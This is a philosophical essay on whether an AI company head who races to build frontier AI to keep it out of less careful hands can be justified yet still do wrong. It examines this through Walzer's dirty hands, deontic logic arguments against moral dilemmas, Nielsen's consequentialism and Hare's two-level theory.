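# Can a justified AI race still be wrong? The consistency objection to moral remainder

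## The leader who races to keep AI out of worse hands

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who makes the best choice open to her can still do wrong. The race to build advanced AI is a new case of this disagreement. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that if her company stays out of the race, the world faces a 12% chance of catastrophe, because the remaining developers care less about safety than she does. She thinks the chance drops to 10% if her company joins and keeps up, so she joins. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the argument would be the same with others.

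Racing means building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) at least as fast as rivals do, while believing that this adds to the danger from one's own systems. Out of a hundred worlds like the leader's, twelve end badly if she stays out and ten if she races. Racing lowers the total by two, but because her own systems are dangerous, some of those ten may be worlds where nothing would have gone wrong without her. She accepts that for the sake of the lower total. Her defence is a lesser-evil justification, the claim that an act which harms or endangers people is permissible because every alternative is worse.

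Even if the leader's numbers are right and she has no third option, philosophers disagree about how to judge her afterwards. Kai Nielsen and other consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that a justified act is not wrong, so in their view she has done nothing wrong. Bernard Williams, Michael Stocker and Christopher Gowans hold, each in a different way, that something wrong can remain even when a person makes the right choice. Gowans denies that moral verdicts about what to do ever contradict each other, but he still thinks that a person can be unable to avoid wrongdoing.

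### How real company heads defend building it

People who run real companies reason much as she does. Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, yet he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on.

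A more compact version appears in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Writing on the company's behalf, Askell and Carlsmith grant that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and that Anthropic is building it anyway. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. They deny that fearing AI contradicts building it, and the bet does seem to answer that objection. But it doesn't address whether the company could be right to build AI and also do wrong by building it.

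By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that companies must now slow the pace. He still made the worse-hands argument, writing that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that on 30 November he announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Whether a company that does this still counts as racing depends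 on how fast its rivals go, but Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier is the same as the invented leader's.

The real argument and the invented one also share a premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than having fixed odds. The gap between 12% and 10% depends on the same idea, and the leader would have no case if it made no difference who built AI.

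Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also acknowledged that AI could escape human control, as Umoh reported in September in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. His defence relies more on AI's benefits, though. In October, he argued that the world should accept some risk from misuse, scams and hacks because the good that AI does far outweighs them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*), but that it should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement of 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition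 helps prevent a concentration of power, which is about as close as the statement's opening comes to the worse-hands argument.

Altman mostly weighs benefits against risks. Amodei weighs the risk of building AI against the risk of leaving it to others, and also counts the benefits. The invented leader only compares risks, and would race even if nobody gained a cure or any money from it. She is the easiest racer to defend, because nobody can accuse her of endangering people so that other people, or her shareholders, can gain. If even she has done something wrong, a leader who also expects to profit presumably has too.

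The philosophical question is about a leader for whom racing really is the least bad choice. Many people think that no real leader is in that position. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when the only sane thing is to stop.

### Walzer's two politicians

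The political theorist Michael Walzer gave this kind of case its modern name in *Political Action* (1973). He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader with blood up to the elbows asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answered that no one can. In a case of dirty hands, an agent does what is justified but is said to do wrong by doing it.

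In Walzer's first example, a decent candidate is running in an election that, Walzer stipulates, ought to be won. To win it, he has to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer who can deliver votes. The deal involves handing out contracts for school construction over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, puts off his aides when they bring it up, and refuses to work out what the deal would do for his campaign. Walzer doesn't find this reluctance very interesting if it is mere squeamishness, but the candidate may have reasons. Perhaps his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal, or perhaps he suspects that his own ambition makes it tempting. He may simply think it dishonest and therefore wrong. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the candidate should make the deal anyway, and that his supporters should want him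 in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

In the other, more famous example, a politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels during a bombing campaign there. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily throughout his election campaign.

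Walzer says of both men that the act is right and the man who does it is guilty. An act of government, he writes, may be exactly right "in utilitarian terms" (that is, judged by its results) "and yet leave the man who does it guilty of a moral wrong". Elsewhere he calls the candidate's act right without limiting that judgment to utilitarian terms. We know the candidate is doing right, he writes, "because he knows he is doing wrong". So Walzer does not seem to mean only that the act is right by one standard and wrong by another.

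Walzer thinks guilt is more than feeling terrible. He contrasts the politician with a soldier described by Saint Augustine, who fights in a just war and is saddened by the killing. Augustine thinks the soldier has done nothing wrong, so sadness is all anyone can ask of him. The politician who ordered torture believes he did wrong, so sadness is not enough. Walzer thinks this fits how people treat moral rules in general. When they override a rule for a good reason, they know that it still stands and that they broke it.

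Walzer has a test for telling the feeling of guilt from the fact. Armies sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no soldier can be sure he fired a live round. If the execution is not wrong, Walzer is glad when this works, because it spares innocent men a bad feeling. But suppose a soldier believes that the prisoner is innocent and joins the squad anyway for some overriding reason. Walzer thinks that if the blanks comfort him, he can't have taken his belief very seriously. If he did take it seriously, he will know that he is guilty, and the blanks won't change that. The test is persuasive as psychology, but it assumes quite a lot as an argument that the man *is* guilty. A consequentialist would say that if his overriding reason was good enough, he is simply mistaken about himself.

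Walzer says that private people can get their hands dirty too, and some of what he says about politicians also fits the head of an AI company. He says that politicians take chances that put other people in danger, supposedly for everyone's good, and that their rivals set the terms of the competition. They also chose their position. Walzer thinks that people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and that the politician gave up that right. The head of an AI company gave it up too, although nobody elected her.

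The leader resembles the politician less closely in what she does to other people. The politician deliberately has a particular man tortured, while the leader creates a risk and hopes that no harm comes of it. Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, makes a similar point about aid agencies whose food and medicine end up helping to sustain a war. The agencies don't intend the harm and other people inflict it, so Rubenstein calls their hands "spattered" rather than dirty. The leader seems to fall between the agencies and the politician. She doesn't intend the catastrophe either, but part of the danger comes from machines that she ordered built.

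The stakes may give her a better claim to dirty hands than Walzer's own example has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer later narrowed dirty hands to cases of "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is in question. The deal with the ward boss obviously fails that condition, and so do the hidden bombs. A large enough AI catastrophe would meet it, if a 12% chance of one counts as a supreme emergency.

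### Justification, excuse and what is left over

The ordinary ways of defending oneself don't allow for being both right and guilty. Walzer borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses. A person who offers a justification admits the act but typically denies fault, claiming that the act was right and that they are innocent. An excuse typically admits fault but cites something that lessens it, such as ignorance or pressure.

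The leader has a justification but no excuse. She can't plead that her engineers hid the danger from her or that her investors left her no choice, because she knew about the danger and could have stayed out. She would also do the same again. Her justification is that 12% is worse than 10%. Normally a person whose justification succeeds is innocent, but Walzer thinks the leader can be justified and still be guilty.

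Walzer's illustration is Hamlet, who tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." Hamlet is admitting a fault and pleading necessity. The kindness is meant to justify the cruelty, but not so completely that he can say he isn't really being cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that requiring both an admission of fault and a justification tends to collapse the distinction between them, since a justified act needs no excuse. Tamar Meisels, whom the entry also discusses, avoids this difficulty by treating dirty hands as grounds only for an excuse. But her solution gives up the claim that the politician was right to give the order, and little of the puzzle remains without that claim.

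A duty or a wrong is *pro tanto* if it has real weight but other reasons can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a pro tanto duty to turn up, but she should break the promise to help a stranger who collapses in front of her on the way. A verdict *all things considered* is the final one, reached after weighing every reason. The leader has a pro tanto duty not to expose people to danger from her systems. That duty is outweighed by the greater danger from everyone else's systems, so all things considered, she should race.

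That need not be paradoxical, since weightier duties often override others. The dirty hands theorist makes the stronger claim that the whole act, in its actual circumstances, is wrong as well as right.

*Moral remainder* is whatever is left after the agent has made the best choice. It might be a claim that someone still has against her, or guilt that fits the facts, rather than guilt she merely feels. It might also be a duty to repair, which means explaining, apologising, compensating or otherwise answering to the people she harmed or endangered. Walzer, who would both honour such a politician and punish him, tends not to distinguish guilt from debt. But he mentions in a footnote that Robert Nozick had suggested, a few years earlier, that what remains after someone breaks a rule for good reasons may be a "duty to make reparations", and that Nozick did not call this guilt.

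Two questions about the leader remain. Can her racing be wrong even though it is justified? And does she owe anything to the people it endangers, whether or not it is wrong? Someone who follows Nozick's suggestion could hold that she does nothing wrong but still owes them compensation.

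## When "justified" and "wrong" contradict each other

Most analytic philosophers who read Walzer's essay thought it rested on a simple mistake. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, call incoherence the most persistent criticism of dirty hands. They note that, according to Walzer, teachers have sometimes assigned the essay to first-year students as an example of incoherence. If the critics are right, the leader's racing can't be both justified and wrong, whatever the details of her case.

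Applied to her, the consistency objection goes like this:

1. Racing is permissible, all things considered, because every alternative is worse.
2. An act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.
3. So racing is not forbidden.
4. An act is wrong only if it is forbidden, all things considered.
5. So racing is not wrong.
6. Only wrongdoing leaves guilt or a debt behind.
7. So racing leaves no moral remainder.

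The leader herself supplies the first premise, and the second is close to a definition. Logicians have mostly studied that definition and related principles. They have said less about the premises that a wrong act must be forbidden and that only wrongdoing leaves a debt, although a defender of dirty hands can more easily resist these.

### The objection in symbols

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Let O mean "ought to", P "it is permissible to", ¬ "not" and R racing. Then PR means that racing is permissible, and O¬R means that the leader ought not to race, so racing is forbidden. The second premise becomes PA ↔ ¬O¬A, where A is any act and ↔ means "exactly when". Since racing is permissible, ¬O¬R follows. Anyone who also says that racing is wrong, meaning forbidden all things considered, asserts both O¬R and its denial.

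A defender of dirty hands might instead say that the leader ought to race (OR) and that she ought not to race (O¬R). These two claims do not yet contradict each other. What contradicts OR is ¬OR, the claim that it is *not the case* that she ought to race. Suppose a manager tells a worker to close a door and then tells him to leave it open. The worker cannot obey both orders, but the manager did give both. It would be a contradiction to say that the manager did and did not order him to close it.

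The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites a similar point from the logician Ruth Marcus. She counts a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world where people could obey all of them in every circumstance. The leader's duties to keep people safe from her own systems and to reduce the total danger would never clash in a world without reckless rivals. The entry acknowledges that this is little comfort to someone who has to act in this world.

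The two oughts contradict each other only if we also assume *deontic consistency*, the principle that if someone ought to do a thing, it is not the case that she ought not to do it (OA → ¬O¬A). This principle is hard to reject because it follows from two simpler ones: whatever is obligatory is permissible (OA → PA), and whatever is permissible is not forbidden. If the leader ought to race, then she may race, and if she may race, racing isn't forbidden. McConnell (1978) points out in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that anyone who gives up deontic consistency must also give up at least one of the simpler principles. Even E. J. Lemmon, a logician who believed in moral dilemmas, thought that without deontic consistency, deontic logic would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

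### Two arguments against dilemmas

Defenders of dirty hands usually start with a person who ought to do each of two things but can't do both, rather than with a single act that is both required and forbidden. If neither requirement overrides the other, she is in a moral dilemma. The standard example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

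In *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, de Wijze (2022) stipulates that every case of dirty hands is a genuine dilemma. If genuine dilemmas are impossible, then so are dirty hands as he defines them. There are two standard arguments that genuine dilemmas are impossible.

One of them combines deontic consistency with a principle that can be called *inheritance*: □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ means "necessarily". If someone ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily involves another, she ought to do the other too. For example, if a nurse ought to reach a patient across a river and can only get there by the bridge, she ought to take the bridge. For the leader, let A be keeping people safe from her own systems and B be lowering the total danger from 12% to 10%. Suppose for now that she is strictly required to do each.

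1. She ought to do A (OA).
2. She ought to do B (OB).
3. She cannot do both.
4. So doing B necessarily involves not doing A: □(B → ¬A).
5. By inheritance, since she ought to do B, she ought not to do A (O¬A).
6. By deontic consistency, since she ought to do A, it is not the case that she ought not to do A (¬O¬A).

The last two lines contradict each other. So one of the two principles is false, or nobody is ever in the situation the first three lines describe.

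The other argument has the same first three lines but relies on different principles. The first is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is required to do what she cannot do (OA → CA, with C for "can"). The second is *agglomeration*, which says that if someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both, or (OA & OB) → O(A & B).

1. She ought to do A (OA).
2. She ought to do B (OB).
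3. She cannot do both: ¬C(A & B).
4. By agglomeration, she ought to do both: O(A & B).
5. Since "ought" implies "can", if she ought to do both, she can do both: O(A & B) → C(A & B).
6. She can't, so it is not the case that she ought to do both: ¬O(A & B).

This time the fourth and sixth lines contradict each other.

Strictly speaking, the leader isn't in a dilemma, because one of her duties overrides the other. She is like the man in Plato's *Republic* who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. He has a duty to return it, but Socrates thinks he should clearly keep it. McConnell holds that when one option is the least evil, the agent really ought to choose it. The leader can regret living in a world where such cases arise, but she hasn't failed to do anything she ought to have done, all things considered.

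So even if both arguments against dilemmas succeed, they don't directly show that the leader has done nothing wrong. They refute the view that she is under two final requirements at once, and someone could accuse her of wrongdoing without holding that view.

### What Williams gains by giving up agglomeration

In his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency", Williams answered the agglomeration argument by rejecting agglomeration. He was interested only in conflicts that arise from circumstances. He set aside people whose principles could never be satisfied together, such as a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also thinks he ought to hunt foxes.

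Some conflicts seem to involve just one act. Agamemnon, the Greek commander in the legend, ought to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail for Troy, and he ought not to kill her. Beirlaen (2011) explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that Williams thought this description obscures the source of the conflict. Agamemnon ought to further the expedition and he ought to refrain from killing, and he could do both if a goddess weren't holding up his ships. The leader's case can be analyzed in the same way. She has two duties, which her rivals make incompatible, even though racing looks like one act that she both should and shouldn't perform.

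Williams then argued that anyone who understands such a situation thinks he ought to do *each* of the two things, not that he ought to do both together. Likewise, he can do either one but not both. Without agglomeration, the two oughts don't combine into a requirement to do the impossible, so Williams can keep the principle that "ought" implies "can" and still say that both oughts are real.

*Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation* (Matchett 2011) explains well what this achieves. Moral conflict no longer has to mean that the agent is confused or that she caused the conflict through some earlier fault. As Matchett puts it, the world can be hard to navigate even with an accurate moral compass. On this view, the duty Agamemnon fails to carry out also remains after he has chosen, which Williams needs for his account of regret.

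But rejecting agglomeration, the rule that combines separate duties into one, also blocks inferences that we want to keep. Beirlaen borrows an example from the logician John Horty. Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. Obviously he ought to perform alternative service, but to derive this in standard deontic logic, we first have to combine the two duties: he ought to fight-or-serve *and* not fight. Without agglomeration, the conclusion doesn't follow.

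Beirlaen's repair allows agglomeration only when the agent can do both things. In symbols, if OA and OB, then ◇(A & B) implies O(A & B), where ◇ means "it is possible that". If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten, she ought to do both. If she has promised to meet both of them at seven, she ought to do each, but it doesn't follow that she ought to do both. Similarly, the leader can't combine her duty to lower the total danger with her duty to keep people safe from her own systems, but she can combine it with a duty to be honest about what those systems do in tests. She therefore ought to do both of these, and the conflict between her other duties doesn't excuse lying.

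Matchett agrees that this is closer to how people reason, but also suggests that without any agglomeration, an agent who had carried out one duty would be free of the others. That seems too strong. Each duty would still hold on its own, but we couldn't draw conclusions from several of them together.

Neither Williams's proposal nor Beirlaen's repair answers the inheritance argument, because that argument doesn't use agglomeration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas describes it as odd that most of the debate has been about agglomeration, and suggests that Williams's influence is the reason. Deontic consistency and inheritance are more plausible as conceptual truths than the principles Williams discussed, so an opponent of dilemmas does better to rely on them.

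Inheritance is the weaker of the two. It leads to a puzzle about the Good Samaritan, who ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten. He can't help a beaten man unless somebody has beaten him, so inheritance seems to imply that somebody ought to have beaten him. A defender of dilemmas could similarly argue that the leader ought to reduce the total danger, which involves exposing people to her systems, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to expose them.

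One can also resist the argument against dilemmas more narrowly, by limiting the inheritance principle to logical consequences. In standard deontic logic, "necessarily" in that principle usually means logical necessity, but the argument needs physical necessity, because no law of logic prevents the leader from fulfilling both duties. Someone who agrees with Williams that the world creates the conflict could accept this limit, and then the argument fails. But it would no longer follow that the nurse ought to take the bridge, and most people will want to keep that conclusion.

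### De Wijze's two targets

De Wijze calls these two proofs the arguments from deontic logic. He hopes to raise enough doubt about them that philosophers will treat the matter as unsettled and use moral experience to decide it, but he doesn't claim to refute them.

His first reply, taken from the philosopher Theodore Weber, is that the agglomeration argument is circular. People find it obvious that "ought" implies "can" only because they already believe that a person can always avoid doing wrong, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Someone who believes that a good God would never force people to choose between sins will naturally accept the principle, but this gives nobody else a reason to.

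De Wijze also borrows a chess analogy from John Holbo. A king may not move into check and must always move out of it. A checkmated player can't obey both rules, yet nobody concludes that checkmate is impossible or that the rules of chess are incoherent. The analogy shows that sensible rules can leave someone without a legal move. It is less clear that it shows unavoidable wrongdoing, because the game ends at checkmate without the player breaking a rule. De Wijze acknowledges in a footnote that an agent in a moral dilemma still has to act, but this difference matters more than he allows.

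Finally, he cites studies by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, who gave people stories about agents who were unable to do something. People consistently said the agents were obliged to do it anyway, which counts against the idea that "ought implies can" is obvious. Philosophers give similar examples, such as Adams, who has promised to meet Brown in a bar at five and deliberately stays at work until he can't get there in time. It would be strange if this cancelled his obligation. Beirlaen, who defends the principle, answers that morality would be empty if people could escape their duties by making themselves unable to perform them, so an agent who does this isn't behaving in the rational way that morality presupposes. That describes what is wrong with Adams, but it doesn't really explain why he is no longer obliged to turn up.

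All three replies concern the agglomeration argument, and mostly the principle that "ought" implies "can". Doubts about that principle don't answer the inheritance argument, which de Wijze sets out in an appendix, or the one-line contradiction between "permissible" and "forbidden". If the claim is that racing is both permissible and forbidden in the same sense, there is no tie for moral experience to break.

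De Wijze's other target, which he calls the all-things-considered argument, is closer to what Nielsen and most critics have in mind. It begins with two kinds of reasons. Contributory reasons count for or against an act, and other reasons can outweigh them. An all-things-considered reason results from weighing all the contributory reasons, and nothing can outweigh it. Calling an act right means that an all-things-considered reason supports it. Moral principles aren't absolute, so when two clash, each supplies a contributory reason and the weighing produces one verdict. But the defender of dirty hands says the act is both right and wrong, which would require a second all-things-considered verdict, this one against the act, and there can only be one.

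In the leader's case, the verdict is that she should race. According to this argument, calling her racing wrong as well means weighing everything a second time and getting the opposite answer.

The argument is valid only if "wrong" means "wrong all things considered". The legal philosopher John Gardner called this the closure view, and a defender of dirty hands ought to reject it. De Wijze rejects it too, for several reasons. He takes from Stocker the idea that a bad feature of an act can count twice, once when the agent works out which act is best and again on its own. A stronger reason defeats the bad feature as a guide to action, but the act still has that feature. He takes from Williams the idea that moral claims are in one respect more like desires than beliefs. Someone gives up a belief when she finds out that it is false, but a desire that loses out to another desire may go on troubling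 her.

This can't apply to every defeated reason. If a father breaks a promise to take his child to the park because he has to look after someone who is very ill, de Wijze thinks that he should regret it but that nothing further remains. If a police chief justifiably threatens to torture a kidnapper to save a child, de Wijze thinks that a serious moral remainder is left. He explains the difference with Lisa Tessman's distinction between negotiable and non-negotiable moral requirements. The father's promise is negotiable because another outing and an ice cream can make up for the missed trip. A requirement is non-negotiable when nothing could replace or compensate for what is lost when someone breaks it.

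De Wijze offers further evidence from an emotion he calls tragic remorse, a kind of guilt and shame felt by people who dirty their hands. They don't think they are bad people, but they feel that the act has compromised them. De Wijze thinks a moral theory should explain this feeling rather than dismiss it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, Nielsen expects people in these situations to feel guilty but denies that this makes them guilty. The feeling alone doesn't favour either view.

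### Is it morality that she overrides?

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to say that "right" and "wrong" belong to different systems. The philosopher Tony Coady, who wrote the entry on dirty hands, distinguishes two things people might mean when they give morality a special status. Morality is *comprehensive* if it is relevant to every decision, and *dominant* if it overrides all other considerations whenever it is relevant. Someone could hold that it is comprehensive but not dominant. The act would then be morally wrong but still right to do, because in rare emergencies some non-moral necessity overrides morality.

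Defenders of dirty hands disagree with political realists such as E. H. Carr, who described the realist view as holding that no ethical standards apply between states. On that view, a leader who breaks a moral rule in foreign policy has nothing to be sorry for, whereas defenders of dirty hands think she does, because morality applied and she went against it.

It is hard to say what the necessity consists of. Britain's leaders could have refused to bomb German cities, so it can't mean that the agent had no choice. Coady turns to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others". The argument that a careful company can't hold back alone is somewhat similar. But Coady also describes a debate in the concentration camp at Belsen between Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived and recorded it in her diary, and a professor who argued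 that the need to survive had replaced morality there. She understood his argument and thought it was wrong. Coady concludes that this version of dirty hands may be coherent but false.

This version also doesn't fit the leader. She races so that fewer people will be in danger, which is clearly a moral reason. The version would suit someone who raced to save her company, or to keep her country ahead, and who admitted that morally she should have stayed out. The leader doesn't admit that, and her lesser-evil justification is supposed to show that morality permits her to race.

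Perhaps morality contains conflicting standards. Max Weber contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, which he illustrated with the Christian who acts rightly and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, which makes people answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. In his later work, Walzer described a morality of rights that governs normal times and a "utilitarianism of extremity" that takes over in an emergency. Racing could be permissible by one of these standards and forbidden by the other without contradiction, just as a move can be legal in one game and illegal in another.

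Another form of the idea relies on roles. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that public office comes with duties that conflict with those of private life, so a politician may do right in her role and wrong by her personal morality. Coady objects that this gets the usual relation between roles and morality backwards. A counsellor at the University of California once learned that a client planned to kill a former girlfriend, Tatiana Tarasoff. He broke confidentiality and told the police, who investigated but took no further action, and the client killed Tarasoff. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family as well. General morality overrides the duties of a role in an emergency, whereas dirty hands would need the role to override general morality. The leader's role is especially unlikely to do that, since running a company gives her duties to its owners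 but no obvious special licence to protect humanity.

Without roles, a defender of the divided-morality view still has to say what she should do. If consequences outweigh the claims of rights, there is one verdict. If neither side outweighs the other, she is in a genuine dilemma after all and the inheritance argument applies to her. Walzer says that the utilitarian side overrides the other in an emergency, so he seems to hold that the agent is guilty of acting against rights even though they are outweighed.

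### Outweighed, but still wrong?

The remaining way out, and the most popular, is to say that the leader's racing is permissible all things considered and *pro tanto* wrong. Eggert (2023) takes this line in *Dirty Hands Defended*. It is formally consistent. If O* stands for a pro tanto ought, PR and O*¬R can both be true, because the rule that a permissible act is not forbidden concerns final verdicts, and O* isn't a final verdict. Gowans can also avoid the contradiction by using "wrong" in a different sense from "forbidden all things considered". He rejects conflicting final verdicts (the dilemmas thesis) but accepts unavoidable wrongdoing (the remainders thesis).

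The critic replies that this gives up the interesting claim. Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, asks whether politicians who take horrible measures to avoid worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. In a passage that de Wijze quotes from the paper's first publication in 1996, he answers that they do things which would normally be "horribly wrong" but are not wrong everything considered. He does not deny that there were reasons against the act, and the all-things-considered argument allows for reasons that other reasons outweigh. So if "pro tanto wrong" only means that there was a serious reason against racing and that a stronger reason defeated it, Nielsen can agree and still say that the leader did nothing wrong.

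De Wijze can't be satisfied with that meaning either. The father had a real reason to go to the park, and a stronger reason defeated it, yet de Wijze himself thinks no moral remainder is left. A defender of dirty hands must also hold that the people the leader's systems endanger still have a claim against her, even though she was right to act against it, and that this claim justifies guilt or calls for repair.

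No principle of deontic logic rules this out or supports it. Deontic consistency, inheritance, agglomeration and "ought implies can" concern which requirements an agent can be under when she acts, not what other people may demand of her afterwards. Matchett similarly objects that Beirlaen's improved logic leaves room for Agamemnon's regret but can't by itself explain why he feels it or why a decent person should.

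The premise that only wrongdoing leaves guilt or a debt therefore needs a defence of its own. Someone injured by one of the leader's systems could accept both proofs against dilemmas, agree that racing was the best choice, and still think the leader owed him an explanation. Nielsen would need a moral argument to show that this person was mistaken.

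## Nielsen and the consequentialist case that nothing wrong remains

Nielsen's moral argument starts from the claim that killing, oppression and suffering are sometimes unavoidable. He thinks a person who has to choose between two evils ought to choose the lesser. In *Politics and Morality*, a collection that includes Nielsen's essay, the editor Primoratz (2007) reports that Nielsen calls all talk of having to do wrong in order to do right "paradox-mongering".

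According to Nielsen, the politician who orders the torture is in a horrible situation but not a dilemma, because people in his position can often find out what they ought to do. Nielsen thinks that once the politician has found out and done it, he has no reason to feel guilty. Nielsen admits that it is often hard to tell whether a normally forbidden act would leave less evil in the world. When it would, he thinks morality itself demands the act and anyone who denies this is being evasive. Nielsen also complains, in the passage de Wijze quotes, that it is hard enough to work out which evil is the lesser and steel oneself to do it without making "a conceptual and moral dilemma out of it as well".

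### What weak consequentialism leaves open

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen calls himself a "weak consequentialist" and disavows utilitarianism, the view that only the good and bad results of an act matter. Defenders of dirty hands tend to assume that their critics hold that view. Primoratz explains weak consequentialism as the view that nobody can mark out in advance a class of acts whose consequences never bear on whether they are right. As Nielsen writes, "In morality, it all depends". Unlike an absolutist, who says that torture is wrong whatever happens, a weak consequentialist may think that torture is wrong in practically every case but won't say so of the next case before looking at it.

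This is a much smaller claim than the utilitarian's. Someone could accept it and still think that promises and rights matter apart from any good they do. Primoratz suggests that it may even suit this kind of pluralist better than it suits a utilitarian.

The claim is modest enough that Walzer can accept it too. He presents dirty hands as a way to reject absolutism without denying that the dilemma is real, and he agrees that the politician should order the torture. Weak consequentialism can therefore explain why the order was right, but to show that nothing wrong remains, Nielsen still needs the consistency objection's premise that an act is wrong only if it is forbidden all things considered.

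His rule that one should always choose the lesser evil doesn't supply this premise either. If "evil" means only death, pain and other bad results, the rule is roughly the utilitarianism he disavows. If "evil" also covers broken promises and violated rights, the rule is to do whatever is least bad overall, and hardly anyone except an absolutist would object to that.

By the same rule, the candidate who makes a deal with the ward boss has clean hands if enough depends on the election; otherwise, the deal is ordinary corruption. Andrew Alexandra, another contributor to Primoratz's collection, doubts that the demands of the candidate's job can justify the deal, since no politician could publicly admit to being willing to make it, or want every politician to be willing. A weak consequentialist can take this seriously, because the effect of such deals on elections is one of the consequences. She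 and Alexandra would disagree about whether the deal is the lesser evil, and neither would need to call it both right and wrong.

### Hare on guilt without wrongdoing

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher whose theory led him to utilitarian conclusions, took the feeling of guilt more seriously than Nielsen did. Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) begins with a notice outside a Yorkshire church: "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." He ended up fairly close to this view but thought it needed an explanation of why people feel guilty for doing what they think they ought to do.

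Hare's best example comes from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a small warship has to decide whether to drop depth charges on an enemy submarine. If he doesn't, it will escape and sink more ships, but if he does, he will kill the survivors in the water. He drops them, in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none. In another example, Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is certain he ought to lie to the guards, and even thinks he is being rather heroic, yet he feels guilty as he lies.

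Hare distinguishes regret, remorse and compunction. Regret is sorrow that something bad happened, whatever the cause. If children miss a picnic, regret is just as fitting when rain is to blame as when a person is. Remorse includes the thought that one ought not to have done what one did. Compunction is a similar unease that comes before or during the act. The commander doesn't think he ought to have held back, so remorse seems irrational for him, but his anguish also seems to be more than regret.

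To explain it, Hare divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they learned when young, such as not lying and not killing, and that are backed by strong feelings. The principles have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to fit new situations. Hare asks anyone who would rather judge each case afresh to imagine driving a car while deciding from scratch, at every moment, how to steer and brake.

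At the critical level, people work out what to do when principles conflict and which principles are worth teaching. Hare thinks moral judgments must apply equally to every exactly similar case, including imaginary ones in which the people have changed places. Whoever makes a judgment must therefore be able to accept it from the position of each person affected. Only a judgment that is best on balance for everyone meets this requirement. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses could do all its moral thinking at this level, but humans need both levels.

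The commander's anguish is then what we should expect from a good upbringing. Parents can't train a child to feel bad about killing only when it is wrong, because the child would need an archangel's knowledge to tell the cases apart. They can instead attach the feeling to killing in general, and it will then also trouble people in the rare cases where killing is right. Hare makes a similar point about seat belts. If they reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, it is rational to wear one. He also says that lie detectors work because decent people's skin reacts when they lie, and he is glad that his does.

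In a sense, the man at the Berlin Wall still thinks he ought not to lie, because he hasn't given up the principle. But other considerations can override that principle, and at the critical level he has done nothing wrong.

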